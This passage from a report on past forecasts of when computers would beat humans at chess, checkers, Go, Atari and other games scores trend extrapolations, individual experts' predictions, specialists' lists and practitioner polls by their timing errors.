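The forecaster also has to choose the scale on which to fit a straight line. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, computer scientist Ed Felten discussed this choice using a second scale he called ExpElo, which exponentiates every Elo rating. Both scales give the same predictions for games between any two players, but steady growth in Elo is exponential growth in ExpElo. Suppose a program rises from 2000 to 2400 Elo in ten years and the champion is at 2800. A straight line on the Elo scale reaches the champion in ten more years. If ExpElo is set so that the program started at 1, the program is now at 10 and the champion is at 100, so a straight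 line takes another hundred years.

Felten preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate over AI progress, and because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are evenly spaced on it. Forecasters have a more practical reason to prefer it, because chess programs improved at a roughly constant rate on that scale. But they could know this only after watching the programs for some years.

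### Chess lines from 1980 and 1990

Grace puts the rating of the best chess programs in 1980 at around 2000. She also cites a 1994 calculation by L. Stephen Coles that the best program's rating had grown by roughly 40 points a year since 1960. The leading programs on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list gained about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. The ratings on Moravec's chart rise by about 46 points a year.

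A forecaster in 1980 with Moravec's starting point would have seen a rise from 800 to 2000 in 24 years, or 50 points a year. Anatoly Karpov, the champion at the time, had a rating of roughly 2700, so a straight line would have reached that level in 1994. A target of 2800, to allow for stronger future champions, would have moved the date to 1996.

By 1990 the forecaster had ten more years of data but had to choose between two programs. Hitech's rating of 2400 implies a gain of 40 points a year since 1980 and a crossing in 2000. Deep Thought's official rating of 2552 implies 55 points a year and a crossing at the end of 1994, while its recent results, at about 2600, imply a crossing in 1993. The champion's level was uncertain too. Kurzweil used 2800, but Deep Thought's makers described a rating of 3400 as some 500 points above Kasparov's record, which puts him near 2900 on their scale.

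| Line drawn in the middle of | Best program | Gain per year | Champion | Crossing | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 2000 | 50 | 2700 | Mid-1994 | −0.3 |
| 1980 | 2000 | 50 | 2800 | Mid-1996 | −0.1 |
| 1990 | 2400 (Hitech) | 40 | 2800 | Mid-2000 | +0.5 |
| 1990 | 2552 (Deep Thought, official) | 55 | 2800 | End of 1994 | −0.6 |
| 1990 | 2552 (Deep Thought, official) | 55 | 2900 | Autumn 1996 | −0.1 |
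| 1990 | 2600 (Deep Thought, recent results) | 60 | 2800 | Autumn 1993 | −1.0 |
| 1990 | 2600 (Deep Thought, recent results) | 60 | 2900 | Mid-1995 | −0.5 |

Every line crosses within four years of Deep Blue's win in May 1997. The lines from 1990 miss by about as many years as those from 1980, despite being ten years closer to the event. An uncertainty of 100 points in either player's rating moves the crossing by about two years whenever the forecaster draws the line, and two years is a much larger share of a seven-year wait than of a 17-year one.

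These lines show how the method behaves, but they don't count toward its forecasting record because their end points were chosen after the event. The rating of 800 for a program from 1956 is also a later estimate. Nobody seems to have published a date for chess based on a rating curve alone. Kurzweil came closest. He started from a rating gap, but used the growth of computing power to predict when it would close. Grace's account of Coles's line gives its slope but no date for overtaking the champion.

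Rating lists can also mislead. The top rating on the Swedish list jumped in 2008, and Constantin, in a blog post on trends in AI performance, linked the jump to better hardware. Grace found that the list had introduced faster computers and a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, at the same time. Two other lists jumped at about the same time without changing their hardware, so the new program must explain a good part of the jump. At the start of 2012, one of those two lists lowered the ratings of all its leading programs by around 200 points, so a line fitted across that date would have shown chess programs getting worse. The older programs still existed, so the drop can only have come from a change in how the list calculated ratings.

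### Joining two scales in Go

Chess programs played rated games against people, but Go had no single list that ranked both the programs and the top professionals. A forecaster had to combine the ranks that programs earned against amateurs online with the handicaps they needed against professionals.

Amateur Go ranks count down through the kyu grades to 1 kyu and then up from 1 dan, and each grade is supposed to be worth one handicap stone. On the KGS server, the Go program Zen rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012). From the same account's rating history, Grace found that Zen gained close to one grade a year. She estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades.

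The handicap evidence goes back further. Until 2000, the winner of a computer competition called the Ing Cup played insei (teenagers training to become professionals) for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. The programs' record handicap fell by a little under one stone a year, but unevenly. It dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another point stayed the same for three years. From 2008, programs were strong enough to play professionals with handicaps of nine stones or fewer.

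To plot all these games on one graph, computer-go.info assumes that a stone has the same value at every level, that an amateur grade is worth one stone and a professional grade a third of a stone, and that a professional 9 dan is equal to an amateur 9 dan. It counts a handicap of n stones as n − ½. MoGo's win with a nine-stone handicap over the 8-dan professional Myungwan Kim in August 2008 therefore puts the program at about 8⅔ − 8½ = 0.2, between 1 kyu (0 on this scale) and 1 dan. Zen's win with a four-stone handicap over Masaki Takemiya, a 9 dan, in March 2012 puts it at 9 − 3½ = 5½ dan, close to its KGS rank of 5 dan.

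This agreement is encouraging, but the assumptions behind it are weak. The site treats server ranks and national ranks as equal, though it warns that they differ considerably. Readers of the 2012 blog post argued that Zen's 5 dan on KGS was worth only about 3 dan in Europe, and the blogger eventually accepted this as reasonable. If programs gained one stone a year, that two-grade difference would delay the crossing by two years. In *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, a member of the Go forum Life in 19x19 pointed out that a rank earned against casual opponents may also overstate a program's strength, because they don't study its weaknesses.

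Professional ranks are also unreliable. In another thread on the forum, *Mamumamu0413's best rating site ever?*, a member graphed the ratings of Japanese professionals and found such a wide spread within each dan that he called the rank meaningless as a measure of strength. The best human was therefore an unknown distance above a typical 9 dan, so both the slope and the end point of the line were uncertain.

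### Yamashita's four years

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake the best humans in four years. This report takes the forecast from Brundage, who called it one year off. Yamashita wrote the Go program Aya and a shogi (Japanese chess) program that won three gold medals, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Hiroshi Yamashita*.

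Brundage summarized Yamashita's forecast before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, so he can't have compared it with the result. The match took place in March 2016, 4.7 years after the middle of 2011, which gives a timing error of −0.2. The error is −0.4 if Yamashita made the forecast in January 2011 and −0.1 if he made it in December. Counting from mid-2011, the rival dates for the Go milestone give errors of −0.1 and −0.6. The forecast is very good on any of these readings. Brundage's summary leaves out the data points and the level that Yamashita counted as superhuman, so nobody can rerun the calculation from it.

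Extrapolating from the KGS ranks gives a similar date. Zen gained three grades between 2009 and 2011, or 1.5 a year, and needed five more to reach 9 dan. At that rate it would take 3.3 years, and at Grace's rate of one grade a year it would take five years. Yamashita's estimate of four years lies between the two.

Ingo Althöfer, who followed computer Go closely, wrote in the forum thread *Provocative Question* that several programmers had expected Monte Carlo tree search to reach a limit soon. He had believed them, but was no longer sure what to expect. There was no sign of a limit in the ratings, so someone fitting a line to them would have ignored the programmers' warning.

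For a while, the warning looked right. Brundage reports that the highest KGS rank held by a program rose more slowly in the years before AlphaGo, and he thought Yamashita would probably have adjusted his date if he had redone the calculation in early 2015. How much the date changes depends on which years the forecaster uses. Suppose the best programs stood at 6 dan in January 2015, one grade above Zen's rank in 2012. A line through all the years since 2009 rises five grades in six years and reaches 9 dan in 2018, while a line through only the last three years rises one grade in three years and reaches 9 dan in 2024.

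AlphaGo beat Lee 1.2 years after January 2015, so these two lines have timing errors of +1.6 and +2.9. An extra three and a half years of data would have turned a good forecast into a poor one. Brundage doubted that a fresh extrapolation would have suggested ten years or more, but a forecaster who trusted the recent trend would have forecast nearly ten years.

Progress sped up again after programmers began adopting deep neural networks in late 2014. By January 2016 an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached 7 dan on KGS, and Facebook's program darkfmcts3 had a solid 5 dan, two or three grades higher than a few months before. A straight line through Zen's 1 dan in 2009 and 7 dan in January 2016 would reach 9 dan more than two years later, but the Lee match was two months away.

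The line predicted too late a date because it did not include AlphaGo, which DeepMind developed privately. A rating curve includes only programs that play publicly. Zen roughly followed the old trend. The forum thread *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, from the summer of 2016, shows it still playing professionals with a handicap of two or three stones.

Brundage argued that forecasters could have allowed for this. The trend came from small teams with modest hardware, while AlphaGo had 15 to 20 people and far more computing power than any earlier Go program, so anyone expecting a large company to get involved should have expected a result ahead of the trend. That is sensible, but it gives up the method's main advantage, because the forecaster must now judge who will spend money on the game, how much and when, which the ratings don't show.

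### Why the method didn't travel

The limit set by perfect play matters more in some games than in others. Felten expected chess ratings to level off within a few years because Ken Regan, who studies computer chess, had put perfect play at about 3600, and the best programs were already at 3400 or 3500. That limit is about 800 points above Kasparov's rating, so a straight line could cross the human level long before ratings had to level off. In checkers, the best human was already close to perfect play.

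This made it hard to measure the gap between Chinook and Marion Tinsley. Tinsley lost only a handful of games in four decades, and few other players were near his level. His results against weaker players could not determine his rating precisely, because the Elo formula is very sensitive at extreme scores. A player who scores 95% is 512 points ahead of the opposition, and one who scores 99% is 798 points ahead, so four points in a hundred games make a difference of 286 rating points. Games between Chinook and Tinsley nearly always ended in draws, and winning a 40-game match by four wins to two, with the rest drawn, is a lead of only 17 points. A yearly series of such figures would be mostly noise.

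Poker researchers used different measures. One was exploitability, the average amount per hand that a perfect opponent would win from a program, which falls to zero as the program approaches perfect play. A forecaster could extend a curve of exploitability to estimate when someone would solve the two-player game with fixed bet sizes. They couldn't use the same curve to estimate when a program would beat people, because nobody can calculate a person's exploitability without a record of what that person would do with every hand. Another measure was win rate, the amount a program wins per hand against a particular opponent. Win rates are noisy because of luck with the cards, and a large win against one opponent doesn't show how the program would do against another.

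StarCraft bots mostly played each other rather than professionals, in annual tournaments and on their own ladders, so a bot's rating could not be used to measure how far it was behind the professionals. AlphaStar's anonymous games in 2019 put a program on the human scale, but it was already in Grandmaster by then, so its rating came too late to start a curve for forecasting.

### One forecaster, two methods

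Brundage also extrapolated scores on Atari video games, and he later graded these forecasts alongside others he had made informally. His record is useful because he used both methods himself, while most comparisons between methods also compare different people.

Researchers test learning programs on about 50 old Atari games. Each program uses the same design choices for every game but trains on each one separately. Researchers convert each score to a percentage, where 0 is random play and 100 is the score of a professional game tester, and take the median or mean across the games. In April 2016 Brundage plotted the best scores to date and drew a straight line and an exponential curve through them. In May he said that if progress was fairly predictable, the best median would be around 190% to 250% by the end of the year.

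He judged that this forecast was about right, since two new DeepMind papers had scores near the bottom and the top of his range. That was generous, because the range was too high unless programs whose settings researchers had tuned separately for each game are counted. He excluded such tuning from his later forecasts. He later gave the best median of 2016 as about 150% without it and about 250% with it. He did not forecast the mean, which grew faster than even his exponential curve.

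In January 2017 he published a longer list of forecasts, each with a probability. Based on the Atari trends, he gave an 80% chance that the best median score at the end of the year would be between 300% and 500%, a 60% chance that it would be between 400% and 500%, and a 60% chance that the mean would be between 1500% and 4000%. He based the other forecasts mostly on his general impression of the field. He gave a 70% chance that a program would clearly beat the human tester at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that was especially hard for programs, and a 60% chance that one of the top three bots in the annual StarCraft competition would use deep learning.

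In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) marked all three trend forecasts as correct. A DeepMind system called Ape-X had reached a median of 434%. The Montezuma's Revenge forecast failed, and the StarCraft forecast narrowly failed because the best bot with deep learning finished fourth. Forecasts about speech recognition and transfer learning, in which a program applies what it learned on one task to another, also failed. His overall Brier score was 0.22, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

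His calculation includes twelve forecasts, but only eleven should count. The extra one is a 60% forecast about the cause of a transfer-learning breakthrough, which he had said he would exclude because the breakthrough never happened. Without it, his score is 0.21. The eleven forecasts are more informative when split by method.

| Forecasts for 2017 | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Atari scores from trend lines | 3 | 0.12 |
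| All others | 8 | 0.25 |
| All others except two near-certainties | 6 | 0.33 |
| Atari scores from trend lines, if only results with similar computing power count | 3 | 0.45 |

Brundage's informal forecasts included two near-certainties, that nobody would build human-level AI in 2017 (95%) and that no human would beat AlphaGo (90%). Without those two, his informal forecasts did worse than always saying 50%. Brundage also concluded that his quantitative extrapolations had beaten his gut feelings, his sense of which research areas were fashionable and the opinions of a few optimistic experts.

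The bottom row of the table comes from an objection by Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist whom Brundage asked to help with the grading. Ape-X used far more computing power and game experience than earlier systems. Among systems with resources comparable to those of 2016, the best median Brundage knew of was Rainbow's 223%. Bellemare thought all three forecasts would have failed if graded only on such systems. Brundage counted them as correct because he had set no limit on computing power when he made them.

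He was right to, since a rating curve is supposed to include gains from hardware. But the objection shows that the forecasts correctly predicted the best score anyone would report, while greatly overestimating how far the algorithms alone would advance. In Go, a sudden increase in spending put programs ahead of the trend, while in Atari a similar increase kept them on it.

The three correct forecasts are also weaker evidence than three independent ones would be, because they all concern the same set of games, and a median between 400% and 500% is automatically between 300% and 500%. Brundage said that he did better on subjects he knew well, and Atari was the one he knew best. He made all the forecasts himself, but he used different methods on different topics, so his knowledge of Atari could explain part of the difference in accuracy.

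His remaining game forecasts were informal and fairly accurate. In January 2015 he expected DeepMind to make big progress on Go in 2015 or 2016, because of early results with neural networks. He gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of beating Lee, which scores 0.12. He also gave a program a 50% chance of beating a StarCraft professional by the end of 2018. AlphaStar did so that December, though on terms that favoured it.

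## Judgements of individual experts

Brundage's forecasts for 2017 were weakest where he relied on his general impression of the field. Most of the famous forecasts about computers and games were made in the same way. Someone who knew the game or the programs well thought about how hard the problem was and estimated how many years it would take.

An expert's estimate of when computers will win at a game can draw on several kinds of knowledge. The expert may reason by analogy, for instance that Go is harder than chess and chess took forty years. The expert may also judge the difficulty from playing the game or trying to program a computer to play it, or may extrapolate from the last few years of progress. Most experts combine these without saying how much weight they give each.

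A forecast of "about ten years" is hard to check when the expert gives no reasoning for it. If it fails, nobody can tell whether the expert misjudged the game, the programs or the pace of research. Hearn's calculation for Go gave a wait four times too long, but anyone can see his assumptions and work out how much each one contributed to the error.

Experts also tend to express uncertainty in words instead of probabilities. A remark like "It may be a hundred years" can't be given a Brier score, and its timing error can be calculated only by treating it as a predicted date.

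### Ten years for chess

In November 1957 the economist Herbert Simon gave a talk he had prepared with the computer scientist Allen Newell. In the published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing.

Simon and Newell based their predictions on recent developments and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", in a passage reproduced in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes another passage, in which they expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future".

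Deep Blue beat Kasparov 39.5 years after the talk. The prediction of "within ten years" sets an upper limit, so the timing error is −2.0 or lower. According to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, Simon acknowledged that he had been off by a factor of four.

That encyclopedia entry describes the forecast as beating a grandmaster, which is easier than becoming champion. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* reports that Carnegie Mellon's Hitech and Deep Thought each beat a respected grandmaster in 1989, so this wording would shrink the error to about −1.7. A strict reader could instead argue that the forecast was not met even in 1997, since Deep Blue's match was not for the world title and no program has ever held it. Levy (1997), a review of two decades of predictions about computer chess, put Deep Blue among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand,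 but did not rank it above Kasparov. The original text is about the champion, and the usual date of 1997 is a fair test of it.

At least one chess player doubted the forecast at the time. In a recollection included in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he writes that he laughed because he "knew too much about chess". He had read the articles about the RAND chess program, by Newell, Simon and their colleague Shaw, and thought the forecast was based on them. He was right to doubt it, but he gives no date of his own, so his judgement can't be compared with the forecast.

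Chess experts could also expect too little of computers. In about 1973 David Levy, an International Master (the rank below grandmaster), said he was "tempted to speculate" that no program would gain his title before the turn of the century. He added that the idea of an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Levy was then halfway through a ten-year bet that no computer would beat him, which he later won.

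Levy's prediction was too cautious, whether or not a program could formally hold the title. In 1973 he ruled out the lower rank for at least 26 years, but programs were beating grandmasters by 1989, a timing error of +0.7 or more. He had changed his mind long before then. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* takes its headline from a 1979 Omni magazine interview in which he said he expected computers to produce a "terrifyingly good world champion". A hard-fought match against a program had done much to persuade him.

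Experts continued to disagree almost until the event. According to the Computer History Museum, a panel at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. In the doctoral thesis *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, Allis (1994) reports that some people still expected it to take decades, and cites the Dutch computer scientist Jaap van den Herik (1983) for the view that it would happen before 2000. Van den Herik was right. If his view were read as a prediction for the end of 1999, its timing error would be about +0.25, roughly as good as any other forecast in this report made so far ahead.

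Someone who asked experts in 1984 when computers would win at chess could have been told "before 2000", "not for decades" or "perhaps never". The first answer was accurate, but the experts' credentials gave no way to tell in advance which answer would be.

### Checkers after Samuel's program

Some people announced success in checkers about thirty years too early. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that improved with experience, which he described in 1959, and it won a game against a human master. Allis says that many people wrongly concluded from this single game that a master-level program existed, and that some believed Samuel had solved checkers. Allis wrote in 1994 that programs had only recently begun to compete with the best human players, and nobody solved the game until 2007.

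One game is very weak evidence of strength. Even a program rated 400 points below its opponent should score about 9% of the available points, so it should win occasionally. The timing error also has no sensible value for claims that an event has already happened, because the forecast wait is zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Allis found the same haste in the reception of the General Problem Solver, which Newell and colleagues described in 1957. Its name encouraged people to expect a truly general problem solver, but nothing close to one existed more than three decades later.

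Allis himself made a much safer judgement about checkers. In a thesis dated July 1994, with a rematch between Chinook and Tinsley scheduled for August, he wrote that it was "not unlikely" that a program would become the strongest checkers player that year. Chinook took the title the next month, though only because Tinsley fell ill. Allis was looking only a few weeks ahead, and he knew that Chinook had lost narrowly in 1992 and how much work its makers had done since. Experts can be well calibrated over a few weeks and still be far off over ten years.

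### A hundred years for Go, then ten

After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, a New York Times reporter wrote about why people would remain the champions at Go. Deccan Herald's *Recognising artifice artificial intelligence* reprints his 2016 look back at that article. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had told him that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans, "maybe even longer". AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than nineteen years later, so the timing error is about +2.4 (+2.3 to +2.5 on the rival dates), or more if "even longer" counts.

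Hut had reason to think Go was hard. David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs of the time, told the same newspaper that brute-force search was worthless for the game. He was right about programs like his, which gained little strength from faster processors between 2000 and 2006. Allis had reported in 1994 that the best programs played like weak club players, and that a beginner could overtake them after a few hundred games. He ruled out neglect as the explanation, since two of the leading programmers were 5-dan amateurs and large prizes were on offer.

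He thought programs struggled at Go because they could not learn from their games, as people do, which shapes of stones are good and which groups will live. Deep search made up for this weakness in chess and checkers, but not in Go. His diagnosis was good, because AlphaGo's neural networks learned this kind of pattern from games.

The same chapter of Allis's thesis describes TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing 1.5 million games against itself. It had just lost to a former world champion by only one point, 40 to 39. Allis concluded that such a network could capture pattern knowledge as well as the strongest human players do. The connection with Go looks much clearer now than it could have in 1994, but it shows why correctly explaining a difficulty doesn't tell forecasters when it will be overcome. Hut's estimate of a hundred years would have been reasonable if the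 obstacle had needed that much work, but nobody in 1997 could say how long it would take to remove.

Go players gave the most pessimistic opinions. Roy Laird, chairman of the board of the American Go Association, doubted that a computer would ever match a human. He told Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* that the game was "too hard" and liked to call it the last refuge of human intelligence. Members of the University of Alberta group that had built Chinook, who were then starting to work on Go, were optimistic. Laird's doubt proved wrong, but he gave no date, so the timing of his forecast can't be scored.

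Rémi Coulom knew the programs better than any of these people, since he had written Crazy Stone, one of the strongest. In 2014 Alan Levinovitz of Wired watched him compete in the UEC Cup, a yearly tournament in Japan. American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”* (2014) dates the Wired article to 12 May and explains that the tournament's two finalists win the right to play a leading professional. After the match, Levinovitz asked when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom said "maybe ten years", adding that he didn't like to make predictions (Infoproc, 2014).

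Lee's defeat came 1.8 years after the article, so the timing error is +2.4 (+2.8 if the win is dated to October 2015, +1.7 if it is dated to May 2017). On a logarithmic scale, Coulom was at least as far off as Simon and Newell unless the May 2017 date is used.

There were grounds for his answer. Programs had been beating top professionals with four handicap stones since 2012, but had not reduced the handicap further. Later in 2014, Crazy Stone lost a five-game match on even terms to a strong amateur, Franz-Jozef Dickhut, though it won the first game. A simple rule would still have been more accurate. At Grace's rate of one stone a year, programs would have needed four years to make up the four stones, which gives an error of +1.1.

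### Why ten years keeps coming back

In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu estimated that computers would win at Go in ten years. Hearn thought ten years was reasonable in 2008, and Coulom also said ten in 2014. If all three remarks are treated as predicted dates, their timing errors are about +0.25, +0.4 and +2.4. The errors differ mainly because the estimates hardly changed while the event got closer.

An expert who always predicted that computers would win at Go in ten years would have been right to within a factor of two from 1996 to 2011, when the win was between five and twenty years away. Before then the prediction would have been too optimistic, and afterwards increasingly pessimistic. In 1957 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would win at chess within ten years, but it took almost forty. One accurate prediction of ten years is therefore weak evidence of an expert's skill, since its accuracy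 may depend only on when the expert was asked.

Experts also had to judge recent progress from the work they could see. *Two-Player Perfect Information Games*, a set of lecture notes by Tsan-sheng Hsu dated 22 October 2015, said that Go had seen no major breakthrough, theoretical or practical, since 2012. That was a fair account of the published work, but AlphaGo beat Fan Hui that same month, and DeepMind kept the result to itself until January 2016.

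Dated forecasts by named researchers seem to be rarer for poker and StarCraft than for chess and Go. One is Brundage's, which gave a 50% chance that a computer would beat a StarCraft professional by the end of 2018. Jon Dodge said he was surprised at how soon AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, but this can't be scored as a forecast because he said it after the result, and people adjust their memories of what they expected.

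### Forecasting sixteen games at once

Individual remarks are a poor sample because people repeat the ones that turned out spectacularly wrong. A list of forecasts that experts made at one time, with none picked out afterwards, is a better test. Victor Allis, Jaap van den Herik and Bob Herschberg made such a list in 1990, forecasting how strong programs would be in 2000 at every game in the Computer Olympiad, a tournament for game-playing programs. They published it in 1991 as "Which games will survive?".

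They placed each game at one of five levels. From highest to lowest, these were solved, definitely better than the best human, equal to the best human, grandmaster strength (beating most human players), and amateur strength. Tsan-sheng Hsu's *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (2024), a later edition of the lecture notes, reproduces the list and the definitions.

The reasoning drew on the size of each game, and Allis's thesis sets out how to measure this. The state-space complexity is the number of legal positions that players can reach from the start. In tic-tac-toe each of nine squares can be empty or hold either mark, which gives at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. Only 5,478 of them can occur in a real game. The game-tree complexity is the number of final positions in the search needed to settle the opening position. For a game with an average of b legal moves and an average length of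 d plies, it is roughly

b^d

For chess, with 35 moves and 80 plies, this gives about 10¹²³. For Go, with 250 moves and 150 plies, it gives about 10³⁶⁰.

In 1994, Allis estimated that a game could be solved by listing all its positions if it had no more than about 10¹¹. Nine men's morris, an old board game in which players form rows of three, has about 10¹⁰ and was solved in 1993. Awari, an African game in which players move seeds around a board, has about 10¹², and storing them would have taken two terabytes of disk space. Go-moku, or five in a row, has up to about 10¹⁰⁵ positions, far more than chess, yet Allis solved it in 1992. The first player can win by making a series of threats that the opponent has to answer, so the program could ignore most other moves.

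A forecaster could estimate when a game would be solved from its number of positions and an assumed rate of growth in how many positions computers could list. By Hsu's figures, that limit rose from 10¹¹ in 1994 to about 10¹³ in 2007, doubling about every two years. At that rate it would have reached awari's 10¹² positions around 2000 or 2001, and researchers solved the game in 2002. For checkers, which Allis gave as having 10¹⁸ positions, the same method gives a date around 2040. Chinook's makers solved checkers in 2007 because they needed the values of only a small part of those positions. They combined forward search with an endgame database, which Allis had said in 1994 might be enough.

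Game-tree size is a looser guide to playing strength. Checkers has a game tree of about 10³¹, Othello 10⁵⁸, chess 10¹²³, shogi 10²²⁶ and Go 10³⁶⁰, and programs overtook the best players at chess well before Go. But Othello programs played at champion level in 1980, long before any checkers program did. Chinese chess has a somewhat larger game tree than chess, but Allis thought its programs lagged mainly because fewer people worked on them. Size gives some indication of the order in which programs will win at games, but predicting the year also requires judgement about methods and effort.

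The table covers the ten games on the 1990 list for which the record is clear. A forecast counts as on target if programs had reached, but not exceeded, the expected level by the end of 2000.

| Game | Expected for 2000 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine men's morris | Solved | Solved in 1993 | On target |
| Go-moku | Solved | Solved in 1992 | On target |
| Awari | Solved | Solved in 2002 | Behind |
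| Checkers | Above the champion | Chinook took the title in 1994 and later rated 200 points above any human | On target |
| Othello | Above the champion | Logistello beat the world champion 6–0 in 1997 | On target |
| Renju (go-moku with extra rules) | Above the champion | Solved in 2000 | Ahead |
| Chess | Equal to the champion | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | On target |
| Chinese chess | Grandmaster | Professional 7 dan from 2007 | Behind |
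| Go, 9×9 board | Grandmaster | Grandmaster level in 2009 | Behind |
| Go, 19×19 board | Amateur | Still amateur in 2008, at 1 to 4 kyu | On target |

Six games progressed as forecast, one was ahead of the forecast and three were behind. The misses were modest. From mid-1990 to the end of 2000, the timing errors were about −0.2 for awari, −0.7 for Chinese chess and −0.9 for Go on the small board, though each could be slightly worse because the forecast was a limit.

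Some of these scores depend on interpretation. The solution to renju probably has little bearing on the tournament game, which has special opening rules to even the players' chances. The date for 9×9 Go comes from IEEE Spectrum's account of the program Fuego, which in August 2009 was playing "at the level of a grand master" against the professional Chun-Hsun Chou. This must refer to the 9×9 board, because the following year Chou gave programs a seven-stone handicap on the full board and won.

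Six games on the list are missing from the table. Researchers had already solved Qubic, a three-dimensional form of tic-tac-toe, in 1980 and Connect Four in 1988, so those two entries were not forecasts. For the other four, draughts on the 10×10 board, Scrabble, backgammon and bridge, there is little evidence of how strong programs were in 2000. In 1994 people still disagreed about whether Scrabble programs were better than the best humans, and the strongest draughts program ranked around 40th in the world. If programs fell short of the forecast in all four games, the forecasts were on target or too cautious in 7 games out of 14. If all four forecasts were on target, the figure is 11 out of 14.

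The list also makes the forecasters look better than they were, because some of the forecasts were easy. Othello programs could already match the best humans when the authors wrote, and "amateur" covers any Go program from beginner level to just short of professional strength. A forecaster who expected no change would have got both right. The successes that took some foresight were nine men's morris, go-moku, checkers and chess, and Allis solved go-moku himself. An expert working on a problem knows things about its prospects that outsiders don't, and can also make the forecast come true.

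### The forecasts for 2010

In 2002, van den Herik, Jos Uiterwijk and Jack van Rijswijck reviewed the 1990 list in the journal Artificial Intelligence and made forecasts for 2010. They expected researchers to have solved awari, checkers and Othello by then. They expected chess programs to be better than any human, shogi programs to reach grandmaster strength and Go programs on the full board to remain at amateur level.

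Five of these six forecasts were correct. Researchers solved awari in 2002 and checkers in 2007, and chess programs were well ahead of the champion by 2010. The shogi forecast is less clearly correct. A program beat a woman professional in 2010 and a 68-year-old former champion a little later, which is enough only under the forecast's definition of grandmaster strength as beating most human players. Go programs were at about amateur 1 dan in 2010, according to Hsu, so that forecast was correct too.

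The one prediction that missed was for Othello, which Hiroki Takizawa solved in 2023, giving a timing error of −1.2 or lower. Allis, whose thesis van den Herik had supervised, had made a better judgement in 1994, when he called the chances of solving Othello in the near future "extremely remote". The board fills up as the game goes on, so a database of endings would be far too large, and no short series of threats settles the result as it does in go-moku. Both obstacles remained in 2000. Allis thought the game might be solved in the coming decades only if someone discovered an unknown structure in it, and no one had done so by 2000.

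Researchers could also be too pessimistic about solving a game. Hsu's notes on Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, include an old judgement that nobody was likely to solve the 8×8 version without a fundamental breakthrough. The notes also report that a team solved it in 2009. Another team solved the 9×9 version in 2013.

### Remembered forecasts and the list

The best-known predictions, by Simon and Newell, Hut and Coulom, were wrong by factors of four to more than five. On the two lists, the largest error in any scored game was a factor of a little over two. The best-known predictions were too early for chess and too late for Go, while all four misses on the lists were too early.

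Part of the gap arises because some forecasts are repeated more than others. Writers on overconfidence about computers often quote Simon and Newell's forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and reporters returned to Hut's forecast of a hundred years for Go when AlphaGo won. Van den Herik's forecast that computers would win at chess before 2000 was much more accurate, but it appears in a clause of someone else's thesis. An average of the famous forecasts would therefore depend on which ones people like to repeat.

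The specialists who made the lists also had an easier task than forecasters who must name the year in which a program will beat the champion. They predicted the level each game would reach ten years later, so nobody could answer "a hundred years", and the five levels were broad enough to allow for small mistakes. The lists are therefore better evidence that specialists can tell which games are close than that they can predict when programs will beat the champions. For full-board Go, the specialists correctly predicted "amateur" for 2000 and 2010, but neither prediction gave any hint that the champion would lose in 2016.

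## Surveys and polls of practitioners

Hut's estimate of a hundred years for Go and Coulom's estimate of ten were each one person's opinion, and nobody could know in advance which to trust. A poll combines many opinions, some too optimistic and others too pessimistic, so some of their errors should cancel out.

How much cancels depends on what the errors have in common. Suppose people's timing errors have a typical size of σ, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The average of n people's errors then has a typical size of

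σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If each person's forecast is typically wrong by a factor of four (σ = 2) and the errors are unrelated, the combined forecast of 25 people is typically wrong by a factor of only 1.3. If the errors have a correlation of one half, the combined forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 2.7, and a million people would hardly do better.

The correlation between respondents' errors is rarely small, because practitioners read the same results and answer the same wording. They also choose whether to reply, which favours people with strong views. In the summer of 2015, a poll of Go programmers outside DeepMind could not have reflected the most important work, DeepMind's then-unpublished AlphaGo.

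### Two polls of chess programmers

Ken Thompson, who had tested how much Belle gained from deeper search, recalled in 2012 that participants at a world computer chess championship around 1980 had to predict when a program would beat the human world champion. Most said the next year or within five years, while Thompson said 2011. Deep Blue won about 17 years after the poll, so the timing error is −1.8 for a forecast of five years and +0.9 for Thompson's. This account is Thompson's own recollection, three decades later, of a poll in which he did better than his colleagues.

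At the 1989 championship in Edmonton, David Levy and Monty Newborn asked 43 computer scientists and strong players when a computer would defeat the world chess champion, and they published the estimates in a 1991 book. Jay Whitley summarized the answers when he opened the chess newsgroup thread *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993). The average was 2005 and the median appeared to be 2000, which give timing errors of +1.0 and +0.5 respectively.

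The average and the median differ because a few distant dates pull the average later. The average also leaves out anyone who answered "never", as David Cahlander did, because one such answer would make it infinite. A median can include these answers by ranking them after all the dates.

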